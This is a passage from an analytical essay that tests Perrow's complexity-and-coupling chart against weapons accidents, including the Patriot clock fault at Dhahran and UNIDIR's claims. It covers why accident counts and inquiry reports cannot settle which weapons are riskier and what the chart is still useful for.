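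Ding blames a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors. GAO's account suggests that much of the disconnect was inside the Army. The Army's project office received the Israeli data and could have worked out the 20-hour limit, but assumed that no battery ran for that long. Ding also says the update was delayed because the Army gave it low priority, while Army officials told GAO that arranging wartime transport took time.

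The Patriot case also raises a problem for Ding's remedy, which is to update software frequently based on what users report. The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict as it learned about Scuds. Israeli users helped to reveal the fault, but according to Skeel, an update for the same conflict had created it.

### How good is the evidence for confident placements?

In a 2016 paper, UNIDIR wrote that autonomous weapons would probably be "both highly complex and very tightly coupled", under a heading that calls accidents in such systems inevitable. Earlier, the paper says only that at least some of these weapons would probably fit this description or belong to larger systems that do.

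UNIDIR's examples of accidents include Chernobyl, the loss of two space shuttles, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster and sudden crashes in automated stock markets. None involved an autonomous weapon, and UNIDIR said that few weapons, if any, were yet autonomous in a general way. Even if Perrow had accepted all of these as system accidents, they would show only that complex, tightly coupled systems can fail, not that a particular weapon is such a system.

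UNIDIR describes some aircraft accidents that happened while the autopilot was working correctly, because the pilots misunderstood what it was doing. The operators of an autonomous weapon could easily make the same mistake. This is a reason to expect complexity, but it is little help in judging how much time the operators would have to recover. For example, a sentry gun that waits for approval may confuse its operator and still be loosely coupled.

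### Why accident counts cannot settle the matter

Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is better known than that of most weapons, yet it gives very different rates depending on what an analyst counts:

| Accidents counted | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two friendly aircraft shot down | 11 engagements | 18% |
| Three friendly fire incidents | 12 engagements | 25% |
| Two friendly aircraft shot down | 41,000 coalition sorties | About 1 in 20,000 |

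In the third incident in Ding's count, a US F-16 attacked a Patriot radar, so the Patriot was the target. The numbers are also very small. If the 11 engagements were a random sample, two mistakes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. None of the three rates accounts for the hours the batteries spent in automatic mode, which an analyst would need to compare modes.

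Accidents are so few that even perfect records could fail to show which weapon is more dangerous. Suppose one weapon makes a mistaken attack every 10,000 operating hours on average and another every 5,000. After 10,000 hours of each, there is a 39 per cent chance that the more dangerous weapon will have made no more mistaken attacks than the safer one.

Real records are far from perfect, partly because a missile battery without a data recorder can come close to failure and leave no record of it. The Patriot batteries sent to the Gulf in 1990 had no built-in recorders, and US commanders refused external ones because they feared these might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders used external recorders, and their data exposed the clock fault.

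Published causes are also biased evidence. An expert on military accidents told Ding that boards of inquiry tend to avoid examining the design process because the officers on them do not want to implicate senior officials. The 153-page investigation report on the *Vincennes* never mentioned RCA, the company that developed Aegis. An analyst who used such reports to compare operator error with poor design would partly be measuring what the investigators chose to examine. Civilian records have gaps too. Perrow notes that the petrochemical industry's safety statistics left out the deaths of contractors, who did the most dangerous work.

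Researchers could, in principle, test the chart fairly. People who had not seen the accident records would place each weapon on the chart as used in a stated operating mode. Others, who did not know the placements, would sort the weapons' accidents into system accidents and component failures. The researchers would then compare the rates of both kinds of accident per operating hour, for the same kind of harm. If system accidents were no more common among complex, tightly coupled weapons than among the rest, that would be strong evidence against Perrow. Wolf's refinery studies come closest to such a test, but they did not separate the two kinds of accident. The repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate's 2026 draft defence bill could supply some of the missing data for weapons, if armed forces also recorded operating hours.

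### What the chart is useful for

The chart is most useful for finding questions to ask before an accident. At Dhahran, a reviewer checking for "indirect information" would have asked how the crew could tell that the computer was searching in the wrong place. The crew had no good way to tell, and a simple warning after eight hours of running would have helped even if nobody had found the faulty code. A reviewer checking for "shared parts" would have noticed the clock, because every prediction depended on it.

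These questions are not enough on their own. Ding's work suggests also asking whether the developers know how long crews run the system in practice, and in which mode. Leveson and colleagues start from the harm and ask which limits on the system's behaviour would prevent it, who enforces those limits and what information they need. They have used this method in a safety assessment of the US missile defence system. The method can find dangers just as well in a linear system as in a complex one, and it does not assume that something has to break for an accident to happen.

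The chart is a poor tool for ranking weapons by risk because it leaves out how much harm each weapon could do and how often people use it. It is even worse for forecasting, since it gives no probability of an accident in a year, a battle or a single shot. A defence ministry could reasonably test a weapon harder or build in more slack because it falls in the dangerous quadrant, but the chart is not enough to conclude that one accident in ten years is likely or that a weapon in another quadrant is safe enough to buy.
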